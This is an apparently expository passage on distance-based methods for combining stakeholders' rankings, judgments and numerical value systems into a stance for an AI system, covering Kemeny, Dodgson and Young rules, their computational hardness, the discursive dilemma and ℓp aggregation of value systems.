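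Elkind and colleagues also say that summing Sertel's distance, with unanimity as the consensus, produces the Borda rule, but this appears to be a slip. Under their definition, moving an option to first place adds 2 to the distance if it starts second and 3 if it starts third. With three options, this gives a scoring rule of 3, 1 and 0 points, whereas Borda gives 2, 1 and 0.

If the designer keeps the majority class but goes back to summing swaps, the result is a rule introduced by Elkind and colleagues, called Majority-Borda here. It scores each option by its total Borda points from the bare majority of stakeholders who rank it highest. The three policies tie because each can reach ten first places with 4 swaps. Nine stakeholders rank B second, and five of them could move it to last place without affecting its score, which fits poorly with the aim of finding a stance close to everyone's view.

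### Agreement on a whole ranking

The Kemeny rule requires agreement on the entire ranking. The total number of swaps from the nineteen stakeholders to each possible ranking is:

| CBA | BCA | BAC | CAB | ACB | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 26 | 27 | 30 | 31 | 32 |

CBA wins with a total of 25 disagreements, since it contradicts nine people about C and B, nine about C and A, and seven about B and A. The margin is a single swap, so if one of the six CBA stakeholders put B above C, BCA would become the nearest ranking and the AI system would get B as its policy.

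C had to come first because the Kemeny rule always ranks a Condorcet winner first. If a ranking placed C lower, moving it past the option directly above would match more people's preferences than it contradicted, so each such move would reduce the total distance.

The Litvak rule replaces the swap distance with Spearman's distance, the total number of places moved. CBA and BCA then tie at 44. Fully reversing ABC to CBA takes three swaps and turning it into BCA takes two, but Spearman's distance is 4 in both cases. A designer has a reason to prefer the swap distance if they think someone with exactly opposite priorities is further away than someone who only demotes one policy.

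Strong unanimity doesn't guarantee that the Condorcet winner will be chosen, because a different distance can produce a very different rule. Elkind and colleagues built a distance that produces plurality. Two different rankings are at distance 1 if they have the same first choice, or if moving one or more options from the top of one ranking to the bottom, in the same order, gives the other, as when ABC becomes BCA. All other pairs of different rankings are at distance 2. For the nineteen stakeholders, the nearest ranking is ACB, with a total distance of 19, so A wins. It is hard to think of a moral reason for counting ABC as closer to BCA than to BAC, which only swaps the top two options. By contrast, no summed distance that treats all options alike produces Borda through strong unanimity.

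### Making an option the Condorcet winner

The mathematician Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, proposed a rule in 1876 that picks the option closest to being a Condorcet winner. An option's *Dodgson score* is the fewest swaps between neighbouring options that would let it beat every rival. C already does, so its score is 0. B needs one more vote against C, which one CBA stakeholder can provide by swapping the two, so B's score is 1. A needs three more votes against B and one more against C. Each swap gains A one vote against one rival, so its score is 4.

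Any distance would have chosen C here. A profile in the consensus class is at distance 0 from itself and further from every other profile, so the choice of distance matters only for profiles outside the class. The Condorcet class therefore appeals to a designer who doesn't want the result to depend on a debatable measure, as long as a one-vote majority is enough to decide the question.

Elkind and colleagues point out that the Dodgson rule is neither homogeneous nor monotone, so copying every stakeholder or adding support for the winner can change the result. Replacing the sum with the maximum makes the rule homogeneous. An option's score under this *Dodgson∞* rule is the number of rounds it needs to beat all its rivals, where each round raises it by one place in every ranking where it isn't already first. A and B both need one round, so their scores no longer show that A is further behind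 than B.

### Rules that fit badly

With the nineteen stakeholders, B and C tie for elimination in the first round of the single transferable vote. Whichever stays then beats A, so the tie-break decides whether B or C wins.

The previous section showed that, under mild conditions on the distance and the norm, no votewise distance produces this rule through strong unanimity. The same example of nine stakeholders shows that, under those conditions, no votewise distance produces it through unanimity or majority either. Four stakeholders rank the options ABC, four rank them BCA and one ranks them CAB, and elimination makes A the winner.

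Because relabeling the options doesn't change the distances between rankings, the minimum distance needed to move an option to the top depends only on its current place. Let *s* be this distance for an option in second place and *t* the distance for one in third.

- *Majority.* A and B have four first places each and need one more. For each of them, at least one person has it second and at least one has it third, so the cheapest conversion costs the smaller of *s* and *t* in both cases. A and B tie in the search, but elimination gives A a clear win.
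- *Unanimity.* A needs four conversions at cost *t* and one at cost *s*. B needs four at cost *s* and one at cost *t*. For A to be nearer, *t* must be smaller than *s*, so it must be easier to win over people who rank an option last than people who rank it second. Now the ninth stakeholder switches to CBA. A needs five conversions at cost *t* and B needs five at cost *s*, so A is still at least as near as B. But elimination now makes B the winner.

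No distance produces the single transferable vote with the Condorcet class. In the first example of reporting policies, the Condorcet winner, Late, had only two of the nine first places, so the single transferable vote would eliminate it first. The same results apply to plurality with a runoff between the top two, which is the same rule as the single transferable vote when there are three options.

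A designer who adopts the single transferable vote can't defend its outcome as the one that requires the smallest change of opinion to reach agreement, at least under any of these four definitions of agreement. This doesn't prove that it is a bad rule.

Two other rules find a Condorcet winner by removing or adding voters instead of changing people's opinions. *Young's rule* counts how many voters the designer would have to remove to make an option the Condorcet winner. *Maximin* scores each option by its votes in its worst head-to-head contest and picks the highest scorer. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2018), in *Rationalizations of Condorcet-Consistent Rules via Distances of Hamming Type*, proved that this is equivalent to picking the option that needs the fewest new voters to become the Condorcet winner. If an option without a majority in its worst contest gets *s* of the *n* votes there,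 it needs *n* − 2*s* + 1 new supporters. A gets 7 votes in its worst contest and B gets 9, so they need 6 and 2 new supporters, while C needs none.

Neither count is a distance yet, because a distance must be symmetric and reversing an addition of voters requires a removal. For Maximin, the designer can easily fix this by counting additions and removals together. This still yields Maximin because removing an opponent never helps an option more than adding a supporter does.

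Young's rule is harder, because additions would often be a cheaper route than the removals it is supposed to count. Elkind and colleagues set the distance between a profile and a version of it with *k* voters removed at

2 − 1/(*k* + *M*² + 1),

where *M* is the number of voters in the larger profile. Adding voters makes *M* larger and so always costs more than removing them, and a route that combines the two costs more than 2. For the nineteen stakeholders, C is at distance 0, B (two removals) at about 1.99725 and A (six removals) at about 1.99728. The formula reproduces Young's rule exactly, but those numbers say nothing useful about how far apart people's opinions are.

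Meskanen and Nurmi had claimed that a simpler solution was to combine the Condorcet class with the discrete distance. But this counts how many voters would have to be replaced rather than removed, and Elkind and colleagues found a profile with 29 voters and four options where the difference matters. In it, one option loses to each of its three rivals by 13 to 16, while another beats two rivals and loses to the third by 11 to 18.

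| Operation | Option that loses narrowly to all three | Option that loses heavily to one |
|---|---|---|
| Replace voters | 3 | 4 |
| Add voters | 4 | 8 |
| Remove voters | 12 | 8 |

Replacing or adding a supporter helps the first option against all its rivals at once. Removing an opponent usually helps it against only two of them, because each group of opponents ranks it above one rival. The voter replacement rule matches no rule already in use.

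Young's rule also has an awkward moral interpretation. Although nobody is literally excluded, the rule picks the policy that could win a majority against every rival with the designer ignoring the fewest people. A distance that measures changes of mind at least keeps everyone in the count.

### What the search costs

A designer can apply any of these rules by hand when there are three policies. But a stance on ten yes/no design questions has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible versions, and for some rules the computation grows very quickly with the number of options.

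Rules based on unanimity are usually fast to compute. To find the nearest profile in which everyone puts A first, a program can handle each stakeholder separately, because one person's nearest ranking with A on top doesn't depend on anyone else's. Elkind and colleagues describe this as a local constraint, unlike strong unanimity and the Condorcet class, which constrain the whole profile at once. If the distance treats all options alike, the program needs only one number for each place in the ranking, which is the smallest distance needed to move an option from that place to the top.

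| Rule | Work required |
|---|---|
| Plurality, Borda, Threshold, Simplified Bucklin | One pass through the rankings to count places |
| Maximin | Count votes for each pair of options |
| Dodgson∞ | Raise each option one place at a time |
| Litvak | Match options to places at the lowest total cost, which standard algorithms do quickly |
| Kemeny, Dodgson, Young, voter replacement | NP-hard |

A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. "Fast" means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast method, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

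For Kemeny, the difficulty comes from majorities that run in circles. Take any set of options with arrows between some of them, and look for the order that goes against the fewest arrows, a problem long known to be NP-hard. A designer can disguise it as a Kemeny election:

1. For each arrow from X to Y, invent two stakeholders.
2. One ranks X first, Y second and the others after them in some order.
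3. The other ranks those others first, in the reverse order, and then X and Y.

The two stakeholders agree that X is better than Y and disagree about every other pair. Together they add 1 to any ranking's total distance for each of the other pairs, plus 2 if the ranking puts Y above X. The Kemeny ranking for all the invented stakeholders is therefore the order that goes against the fewest arrows. Anyone who could find Kemeny rankings quickly could also solve the arrow problem quickly.

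Dodgson scores are hard to compute for a different reason. A swap in one ranking may help an option against a rival it already beats, so a program has to choose whose rankings to change, and how far, to cover all the shortfalls with the fewest swaps. Replacing voters involves a similar choice, and Elkind and colleagues prove that the rule based on it is NP-hard by using the problem of whether *k* points in a network can touch every line. In their proof, some voters stand for points and some rival options stand for lines. The favoured option needs one more vote against each of those rivals, and only the voters who stand for the line's two endpoints can provide it. Maximin avoids this choice because every new supporter is equally useful.

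The artificial distance from the previous section, which turns any compatible rule into a search, does not avoid this problem, because a program would need the Kemeny winner before it could calculate that distance for the Kemeny rule.

This kind of hardness concerns what happens as the number of options grows. Elkind and colleagues showed that when there are few options, a large number of stakeholders is not a serious obstacle for summed votewise distances that have whole-number values and can be calculated quickly. For Kemeny, a million stakeholders only make the table of pairwise votes slower to fill in. A program can also avoid trying every ranking by finding the best order for each subset of options, building larger subsets from smaller ones. For 20 options, an ordinary computer can handle the roughly one million subsets, whereas there are 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings. For 1,024 options, there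 are far too many subsets for this method to work.

A designer with a long list can use a Litvak ranking, which is quick to find, to approximate the Kemeny ranking. Spearman's distance between two rankings is always between one and two times their swap distance, so a Litvak ranking's total swap distance is at most double the Kemeny minimum. That bound may be too loose for a contested policy, though, since a single swap separated C from B in the example.

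Many researchers relied on the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* to determine how slow the best algorithm for an NP-hard problem has to be. The hypothesis states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some constant *c* greater than zero. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions with three alternatives each. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof that the hypothesis is false, and Anthropic released its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which an internal Claude model had discovered. Both proofs have computer-checked versions.

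Any lower bound on a ranking rule's running time that assumed the hypothesis is now unsupported. Such a bound may still be true, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes in the blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The proofs that Kemeny and Dodgson are NP-hard still hold because they never used the hypothesis. Whether an NP-hard rule could have a fast algorithm depends on P versus NP, which Fortnow listed as still open in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

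The new algorithms don't make Kemeny rankings easier to find in practice either. Fortnow explains that OpenAI's method gives nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. Translating a ranking of *m* options has the same drawback if it uses one variable for each pair, since 20 options need 190 variables, while the subset method only has to deal with 2²⁰ cases. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider calculates that even the faster of the algorithm's two versions tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

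## Repairing majorities that contradict themselves

An AI system often needs more than a ranked list of policies. To decide whether to alert someone about a user, a chatbot has to answer three linked questions:

- *p*: Is the user at risk?
- *q*: Does a risk of this kind justify breaking confidence?
- *r*: Should the chatbot alert someone?

Suppose everyone agrees that the answer to *r* is yes exactly when the answers to *p* and *q* are both yes. Three stakeholders then answer as follows:

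| | *p* | *q* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Stakeholder 2 | yes | no | no |
| Stakeholder 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's answers contradict each other, even though each stakeholder's answers are consistent. A chatbot that followed the majority would treat the user as at risk and the risk as a good enough reason to break confidence, but it would still tell nobody. Its designer couldn't justify that decision from the chatbot's premises.

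The philosopher Philip Pettit named this problem the *discursive dilemma* in 2001. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces the modern debate to courts. A majority of judges may find that a contract forbade an act, and a second majority may find that the defendant did it, while a third finds the defendant not liable.

Two simple remedies give opposite results. If the designer counts votes only on *p* and *q* and derives *r* from them, the chatbot alerts someone. If the designer counts only the votes on *r*, it doesn't, and the stakeholders have no agreed reason for its silence. The designer could also take the questions in a fixed order and let earlier answers constrain later ones. Each stakeholder's view results from two of the six possible orders, so whoever sets the order decides whose view the chatbot adopts.

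In 2007 Franz Dietrich and Christian List proved that, for sets of questions linked as tightly as these three, only dictatorships meet four conditions. The rule must accept every coherent profile, always return a complete and coherent stance, adopt any answer that all stakeholders share, and decide each question using only the votes on that question. Arrow's theorem for strict rankings is a special case. Distance methods avoid this result by giving up the last condition.

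### The nearest coherent stance

The *Hamming distance* between two sets of answers is the number of questions on which they differ. Only four stances are coherent here, and the table shows each one's total distance from the three stakeholders. In the last two columns, some questions have twice the weight of others.

| Stance on *p*, *q*, *r* | Equal weights | *r* counts double | *p* and *q* count double |
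|---|---|---|---|
| yes–yes–yes | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| yes–no–no | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| no–yes–no | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| no–no–no | 5 | 6 | 9 |

With equal weights, the three submitted views tie. Doubling the weight of *r* selects "no alert", but doesn't settle whether the reason is that the user is safe or that confidence matters more. Doubling the weights of *p* and *q* selects "alert". In this example, the chatbot alerts someone whenever *r* has less weight than each of the other two questions.

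A designer can change the weights unintentionally. Suppose the survey also asks whether the chatbot should keep the conversation private, which is the opposite of *r*. Hamming distance then counts every disagreement about the alert twice, which breaks the tie in favour of not sending it.

In larger groups, the sizes of the majorities usually break the tie. Suppose 101 stakeholders answer, 41 with yes–yes–yes, 33 with yes–no–no and 27 with no–yes–no. The majorities are 74 to 27 for *p*, 68 to 33 for *q*, and 60 to 41 against *r*, which is the same contradiction as before. Overruling a majority adds its margin to the total distance, because the majority now disagrees with the result instead of the minority. The margins are 47, 35 and 19, so overruling the majority on *r* adds the least distance, and the chatbot alerts someone even though 60 of the 101 stakeholders said it shouldn't.

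If those 60 had answered no to all three questions, the vote on *r* would have been the same, but the majority would have been coherent and the chatbot would have stayed silent. Giving up question-by-question voting therefore makes the outcome depend on the stakeholders' reasons as well as their verdicts.

Nehring and Pivato (2018), in *The median rule in judgement aggregation*, call this search for the coherent stance with the smallest total Hamming distance the *median rule*. The Kemeny rule is the special case in which each question asks which of two options is better, and a stance is coherent if its answers form a ranking. They defend the median rule with three conditions:

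- *Ensemble supermajority efficiency.* One stance beats another if it agrees with at least as many majorities of every size, and with more of some size. In the group of 101, yes–yes–yes agrees with majorities of 74 and 68, while yes–no–no agrees with majorities of 74 and 60, so the rule must not choose yes–no–no. The same test must hold when several separate votes on the same kind of problem count as one large problem.
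- *Reinforcement.* If two groups separately choose the same stance, the combined group chooses it too.
- *Continuity.* If a stance wins in a series of profiles that come ever closer to some profile, it is also among the winners there. A tiny group that joins a huge one therefore can't overturn a clear result.

The median rule is the only rule that meets all three, as long as the possible views are varied enough, as they are in the alert example. Reinforcement is consistent with the earlier case of two countries that each chose Early but chose Late once pooled, because it applies to whole stances and the two countries' rankings differed below first place.

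Reinforcement also makes the rule add up plain margins. Without it, a designer could square each margin first. Suppose the designer can restore coherence by overruling either one majority with a margin of 40 or two with margins of 25. The median rule overrules the single majority, since 40 is less than 50. Squaring the margins would overrule the other two instead, since 1,600 is more than 1,250. Nehring and Pivato find Reinforcement most convincing when the distance measures the burden that a compromise places on each person, because burdens add up across groups. It is less compelling if the votes are evidence for an impartial observer, who might give extra weight to a near-unanimous answer.

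They also think that equal weights for premises and conclusions would be arbitrary, and they prove a second theorem for unequal weights. It needs stronger assumptions, which the alert example satisfies only if the designer accepts incoherent as well as coherent answers from stakeholders. The theorem takes the weights as given, so the designer can't use it to decide whether *r* should count double.

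### Other ways to measure the repair

The median rule changes the outcome until it is coherent. A designer could instead ask how much the votes would have to change before ordinary majority voting worked. Miller and Osherson, in *Methods for distance-based judgment aggregation*, compare four methods, and with Hamming distance these disagree about the group of 101:

| Method | What it looks for | Result |
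|---|---|---|
| Prototype (the median rule) | The coherent stance nearest to the votes | Alert |
| Endpoint | The coherent stance nearest to the majority's answers | Three-way tie |
| Output | The fewest changed answers that make the majority coherent | Alert, after 10 changes |
| Full | The same, but every stakeholder must remain coherent | No alert, after 18 changes |

Endpoint produces a tie because it ignores the size of the majorities. A majority in favour of the alert requires ten more people to say yes to *r*. Under Output they can change that answer alone, but under Full each of them must also accept the premise they had rejected, which makes 20 changes. Having 18 of the no–yes–no stakeholders reject *q* as well takes only 18 changes, because each alters one answer and remains coherent. The majority then holds that the user is at risk but that the risk doesn't justify breaking confidence.

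Choosing between the median rule and Full resembles choosing a consensus class for rankings. The median rule finds the nearest profile in which everyone holds the same stance, whereas Full requires only that the majority's answers be consistent with each other. A designer who is satisfied with a consistent majority therefore has a reason to prefer Full, even though it reverses the decision about the alert.

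In 2012, Duddy and Piggins objected that Hamming distance can count a single disagreement twice when questions are linked. If two people both accept *q* but disagree about *p*, for example, they must also disagree about *r*, and Hamming distance counts both differences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Duddy and Piggins instead count the smallest number of coherent changes that turns one view into the other. Yes–yes–yes is then one change from each of the other two submitted views, which remain two changes apart. For the original three stakeholders, the totals become 2 for yes–yes–yes, 3 for each of the other submitted views and 4 for no–no–no, so the tie disappears and the chatbot alerts someone.

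That result is the same as if *r* had no weight. It suits a designer who sees the verdict as only a consequence of the premises, but is less suitable for the stakeholders if some of them are surer that the chatbot should stay silent than they are of their reasons.

Computer scientists reached similar methods through *belief merging*, which combines conflicting databases, sensor readings or expert opinions into one consistent set of beliefs. In the standard framework, by Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez, the designer states *integrity constraints* that the result must satisfy, then picks the permitted state of affairs nearest to the sources. The link between *p*, *q* and *r* is one such constraint. Gabriella Pigozzi applied the approach to the discursive dilemma in 2006.

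Belief merging is useful for surveys because it accepts incomplete answers. It measures the distance from a stance to the nearest state of affairs that a person's beliefs allow. If a fourth stakeholder accepts *q* and has no opinion on anything else, this adds 1 to the total distance of every stance that rejects *q*. The totals become 4 for yes–yes–yes and no–yes–no, 5 for yes–no–no and 6 for no–no–no. The two stances tied at 4 agree that such a risk would justify breaking confidence, but not on whether this user is at risk. Belief merging also counts answers that break a constraint, although it never returns them as the result.

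Konieczny and Pino Pérez distinguish operators that minimize total dissatisfaction from *arbitration* operators, which spread it evenly. Suppose two of three friends want to give someone both a book and a dinner, and the other friend wants to give neither. To minimize total dissatisfaction, they would give both presents. Under arbitration, they would give only one, leaving each friend with one unmet wish. Arbitration doesn't help with the original three stakeholders, though, because each submitted view is at distance 0 from one stakeholder and 2 from the other two.

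Like the Kemeny rule, the median rule is hard to compute when there are many linked questions. The *average-voter rule*, which Umberto Grandi proposed in 2012, is quick because it considers only the stances that stakeholders submitted. It picks the one with the smallest total distance, which is at most twice the total for the best possible stance. If the designer adopted the view of the stakeholder closest to that best stance, the triangle inequality means nobody's distance would grow by more than that stakeholder's own distance from it. Everyone else is at least that far from the best stance, so the total could at most double. The rule also guarantees that at least one stakeholder agrees with the chatbot's whole stance.

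### Exchange rates that don't multiply

Numerical views can contradict each other in the same way. In the earlier example from Conitzer and colleagues, three people gave these exchange rates between acres of cleared forest, gallons of gasoline and bags of trash:

| | Gallons per acre | Bags per gallon | Bags per acre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Person 2 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Person 3 | 200 | 3 | 600 |
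| Median | 200 | 2 | 300 |

Each person's rates are consistent, but the medians aren't. An AI system that used the medians could make an acre cost 300 or 400 bags, depending on whether it compared the two directly or went through gasoline. One of the three medians has to give way, and the next table shows what each repair costs:

| Repaired rates | Linear total | Linear total, smaller forest unit | Logarithmic total |
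|---|---|---|---|
| 200, 1.5, 300 | 602.5 | 2.56 | 3.58 |
| 150, 2, 300 | 652 | 2.065 | 3.58 |
| 200, 2, 400 | 702 | 2.07 | 3.58 |

Minimizing the linear distance, which adds up the plain differences, changes the rate between gasoline and trash because the numbers there are small, so a disagreement about them adds little to the total. With a forest unit 10,000 times smaller, both forest rates shrink to a few hundredths, and changing them adds less to the total than changing the rate between gasoline and trash.

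The logarithmic distance between two rates *s* and *t*, |ln *s* − ln *t*|, depends only on their ratio, so a change of unit doesn't affect it. Reversing a question from gallons per acre to acres per gallon doesn't affect it either, because that only changes the sign of each logarithm.

But the total logarithmic distance is the same for all three repairs. The medians miss consistency by a factor of 400/300, so the logarithms have to move by ln(4/3), or about 0.29, in total. Moving any one of these rates away from its median takes it further from two people and closer to one, so each unit of movement adds one unit to the total distance. The repair therefore adds ln(4/3) whether it changes one rate or is spread over all three. The rule permits any rate from 1.5 to 2 bags per gallon, and the designer needs some other reason to pick one.

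Squaring the logarithmic gaps would break the tie. The result would be the geometric means of the three answers, about 181.7, 1.82 and 330.2, which are consistent whenever each person's rates are consistent. However, a single extreme answer could then change the result a lot.

Conitzer and colleagues derive the logarithmic rule from a few requirements. The total disagreement must be a sum over people and over pairs of activities, and with only two activities the rule must pick the median. They prove that disagreement must then have the form |*g*(*s*) − *g*(*t*)| for some function *g* that always rises or always falls. If a change of unit, which multiplies a rate by some constant *k*, must leave the distances unchanged, then *g*(*kx*) − *g*(*x*) has to be the same for every *x*. Setting *g*(1) = 0 gives

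*g*(*kx*) = *g*(*k*) + *g*(*x*),

and among such functions only logarithms satisfy this equation. The argument treats every pair of activities as equally important, so a designer who cares more about one comparison than another has to depart from it.

Logarithms also make the rule easy to compute, because they turn multiplication into addition. A program gives each activity a number *x* for how bad it is, and the aggregate rate between activities *a* and *b* has the logarithm *x*ₐ − *x*_b. Any choice of these numbers produces consistent rates. For each person's answer *t*, the program adds an error *e* with two conditions:

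- *e* ≥ *x*ₐ − *x*_b − ln *t*
- *e* ≥ ln *t* − (*x*ₐ − *x*_b)

It then minimizes the sum of the errors. This is a *linear program*, a type of problem that standard software solves in polynomial time.

General-purpose software becomes slow with thousands of activities. In *A Better Algorithm for Societal Tradeoffs*, Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2019) developed a faster method that looks for loops of answers that can't all be right. For example, the nine answers about forest, gasoline and trash split into four such loops. Two people who answer 100 and 300 gallons per acre must together be off by at least ln 3, whatever rate the designer picks. The same is true of the answers 1 and 3 bags per gallon, and of 200 and 600 bags per acre. The remaining answers are 200 gallons per acre, 2 bags per gallon and 300 bags per acre. The first two imply 400 bags per acre, so the three must together be off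 by at least ln(4/3). Any consistent set of rates must therefore have a total error of at least 3 ln 3 + ln(4/3), or about 3.58, and all three repairs reach that minimum.

Zhang and colleagues showed that the best collection of loops always gives a bound equal to the smallest possible disagreement. Finding that collection is a well-studied network-flow problem. Their method takes time roughly proportional to *m*^1.5 for *m* answers, apart from a logarithmic factor. In their experiments, the linear-programming software almost never finished the large cases.

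A simpler method, *hill-climbing*, adjusts one activity's number at a time until no single adjustment helps. It was often fast, but Zhang and colleagues give an example with six activities where it stops at a total disagreement of 6 although 3 is possible. With 100 activities and only 100 answers, its disagreement averaged about twice the minimum, but with 500 answers it was only 2% above the minimum. Hill-climbing is therefore poorly suited to a survey that asks each person about very few pairs.

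They also proved that a significantly faster exact method would require a breakthrough on network flows. That breakthrough came in 2022, and Xu, Cheng and colleagues used it in *Aggregating Quantitative Relative Judgments* (2024) to solve the problem in time almost proportional to the number of answers. Their method works for errors raised to any fixed power *p* ≥ 1, and they proved that the problem is NP-hard for powers below 1. The new method is too complicated to be useful in practice. For a designer, collecting the answers is probably the harder task. Conitzer and colleagues expect many people to struggle to name an exact rate, and suggest asking for a range and combining the lower and upper limits separately.

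### Middle grounds between statements

All these repairs return a complete stance, however deep the disagreement is. George and Ozaki (2025), in *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*, look instead for a set of statements that stays close to what people said, even if it leaves some questions open. A *middle ground* must meet five conditions:

1. It is consistent and rules something out.
2. If all the stakeholders' statements are compatible, it is equivalent to all of them together.
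3. Each statement in it is compatible with every single statement that any stakeholder made.
4. Each statement in it follows from what some stakeholder said.
5. No stronger set of statements meets the first four conditions.

The paper's example comes from the Moral Machine experiment, a survey about whom a self-driving car should save. One participant would save one adult and four children rather than two adults, three children and three dogs, and another would do the opposite. A statement between these views is that saving one adult and four children is at least as good as saving two adults and three children. It follows from the first participant's view, because removing the dogs can only weaken the case for the second group. The other participant can accept it too if they preferred the second group because of the dogs.

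Unlike a search for the nearest stance, this search can end without a result. If one stakeholder thinks only safety matters and another thinks only privacy matters, no substantive consequence of one view is compatible with the other. Reporting that no middle ground exists may be more honest than returning a compromise neither stakeholder could accept, but the AI system still has to act.

There can also be several incompatible middle grounds. Suppose one stakeholder would save a child before an adult and a dog before a cat, and another has the opposite preferences. One middle ground puts the child and the dog before the adult and the cat, and another puts the adult and the cat first. Each contains a conclusion that follows from one stakeholder's two preferences and contradicts the other's, so neither is quite in the middle.

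How hard the search is depends on how people weigh values. If they compare options one value at a time, in a strict order of importance, a program can find out whether a middle ground exists by testing two candidate statements per value. If they may also lump values together, as when someone counts adults and children as "humans", even checking whether a set of statements is consistent is NP-complete.

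The definition also applies to views other than preferences, but applying it to the three original stakeholders in the alert example shows a weakness. The statements "*p* and *q* have the same answer" and "at least one of *p* and *q* is true" both follow from the first stakeholder's view, and each is compatible with every separate answer that anyone gave. Together they imply that *p*, *q* and *r* are all true, so the only middle ground is the first stakeholder's complete position, including the alert that the other two reject. If each stakeholder had instead submitted their three answers as one combined statement, the middle ground would have been only "at least one of *p* and *q* is true", which doesn't settle whether to alert anyone.

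The result depends on how people divide their views into sentences, which is not true of the standard form of belief merging. This happens because the third condition applies to each statement in the middle ground separately, not to the whole set. George and Ozaki leave open whether a stronger version of the condition would produce a unique middle ground.

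## Combining numerical value systems, and what the exponent p decides

A designer who records people's views as numerical value systems can always find a compromise, because there are other numbers between any two different numbers. Opposite answers to a yes/no question may have no such middle ground. The designer still has to choose among many possible compromises, and *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) reduces much of that choice to one number, the exponent *p* of an ℓ*p* distance.

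### Two matrices and one distance

Each stakeholder *i* supplies two matrices. The *judgment matrix* *J*ᵢ has a row for each value and a column for each action. Its entries range from −1, if the action strongly demotes the value, to 1, if it strongly promotes it. The stakeholder also scores *not* performing each action. For example, a Western mourner might say that wearing black to a funeral promotes respect, while someone from a culture where mourners wear white might not. The *preference matrix* *P*ᵢ compares the values in pairs on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means indifference. An entry of 0.75 for environmental protection over economic development means a clear but not absolute preference.

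The consensus judgment matrix *J* is the one that minimizes

*U*ₚ = ( Σᵢ *w*ᵢ Σ |*J*ᵢ[*v*, *a*] − *J*[*v*, *a*]|^*p* )^(1/*p*),

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of stakeholder *i* and the inner sum covers every value *v* and action *a*, performed or not. A separate search of the same kind finds the consensus preference matrix.

Lera-Leri and colleagues turn this into a regression problem. They list the unknown entries of *J* in a single column *x*. For each stakeholder, they write one equation per entry, setting the entry equal to that stakeholder's number, and multiply both sides by *w*ᵢ^(1/*p*). This factor becomes *w*ᵢ when the norm raises each error to the power *p*. Stacking the equations gives *Ax* = *b*. No *x* satisfies every equation unless all stakeholders agree, so the designer chooses the *x* that minimizes the norm of the errors, ‖*Ax* − *b*‖ₚ. Linear programming solves this for *p*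 = 1 and *p* = ∞, and a formula solves it for *p* = 2. For other exponents, they use an algorithm that solves a series of *p* = 2 problems and adjusts the weights after each one.

### Median, mean and midpoint

No condition links one entry of *J* to another, so for any finite *p* a designer can minimize each entry separately. Let *a*ᵢ be stakeholder *i*'s number for one entry. When *p* is greater than 1, setting the derivative to zero shows that the best value *x* balances the stakeholders below it against those above it:

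Σ(below) *w*ᵢ(*x* − *a*ᵢ)^(*p* − 1) = Σ(above) *w*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ − *x*)^(*p* − 1).

Each stakeholder pulls the consensus with a force of weight × gap^(*p* − 1), and the exponent controls how much the gap matters.

- *p* = 1: The gap has no effect, so each stakeholder pulls with their weight alone. The result has at most half the total weight on either side, which makes it the weighted median.
- *p* = 2: The pull is proportional to the gap. The solution is *x* = Σ*w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ / Σ*w*ᵢ, the weighted mean.
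- *p* = ∞: Only the largest gap counts, so the best *x* is the midpoint between the lowest and highest numbers.

Suppose three groups with weights 4, 3 and 2 score their preference for privacy over safety at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The median (p = 1) is 0.3, the mean (p = 2) is 0.39 and the midpoint (p = ∞) is 0.55, so the consensus favours safety for the first two exponents and privacy for the third. Some researchers use the mean to combine statistical models of people's moral preferences.

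Weights matter less as *p* grows. At *p* = 11, a stakeholder twice as far from the consensus as another pulls as hard as if they had 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight. In the regression, the factor *w*ᵢ^(1/*p*) approaches 1 for every positive weight, and at *p* = ∞ the weights have no effect.

### Religiosity and permissiveness in 34 countries

Lera-Leri and colleagues tried the method on the European Values Study, a large survey of public attitudes. The stakeholders are 34 countries, the values are religiosity and permissiveness, and the actions are divorce and adoption by homosexual couples. A country's preference for religiosity is the share of its respondents who consider religion important in their lives. These respondents' answers supply the country's religious judgments, and everyone else's supply its permissive judgments. The survey didn't ask about not performing the actions, so the researchers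 scored that by reversing the sign of the scores for performing them.

The next table shows the consensus when countries are weighted by population. The rows for *p* = 2 and *p* = 3 come from a later paper by Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), *Aggregating value systems for decision support*.

| *p* | Preference for religiosity | Adoption, religious judgment | Divorce, religious judgment | Adoption, permissive judgment | Divorce, permissive judgment |
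|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.007 | 0.123 | 0.187 | 0.503 |
| 2 | 0.495 | −0.128 | 0.111 | 0.059 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.521 | −0.154 | 0.080 | 0.015 | 0.364 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | −0.158 | 0.029 | −0.077 | 0.234 |

The consensus shifts from permissiveness at *p* = 1 to religiosity at *p* = ∞, switching between *p* = 2 and *p* = 3. The value at *p* = ∞, 0.580, is the midpoint between Czechia (0.22) and Georgia (0.94). The other 32 countries' values could be anywhere in that range without changing the result.

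As *p* rises, the religious judgment on adoption falls from slightly positive to a clearly negative −0.158. When all countries have equal weight, it rises from −0.288 to the same value. A higher exponent therefore moves the consensus from the median towards the midpoint, without favouring any particular side.

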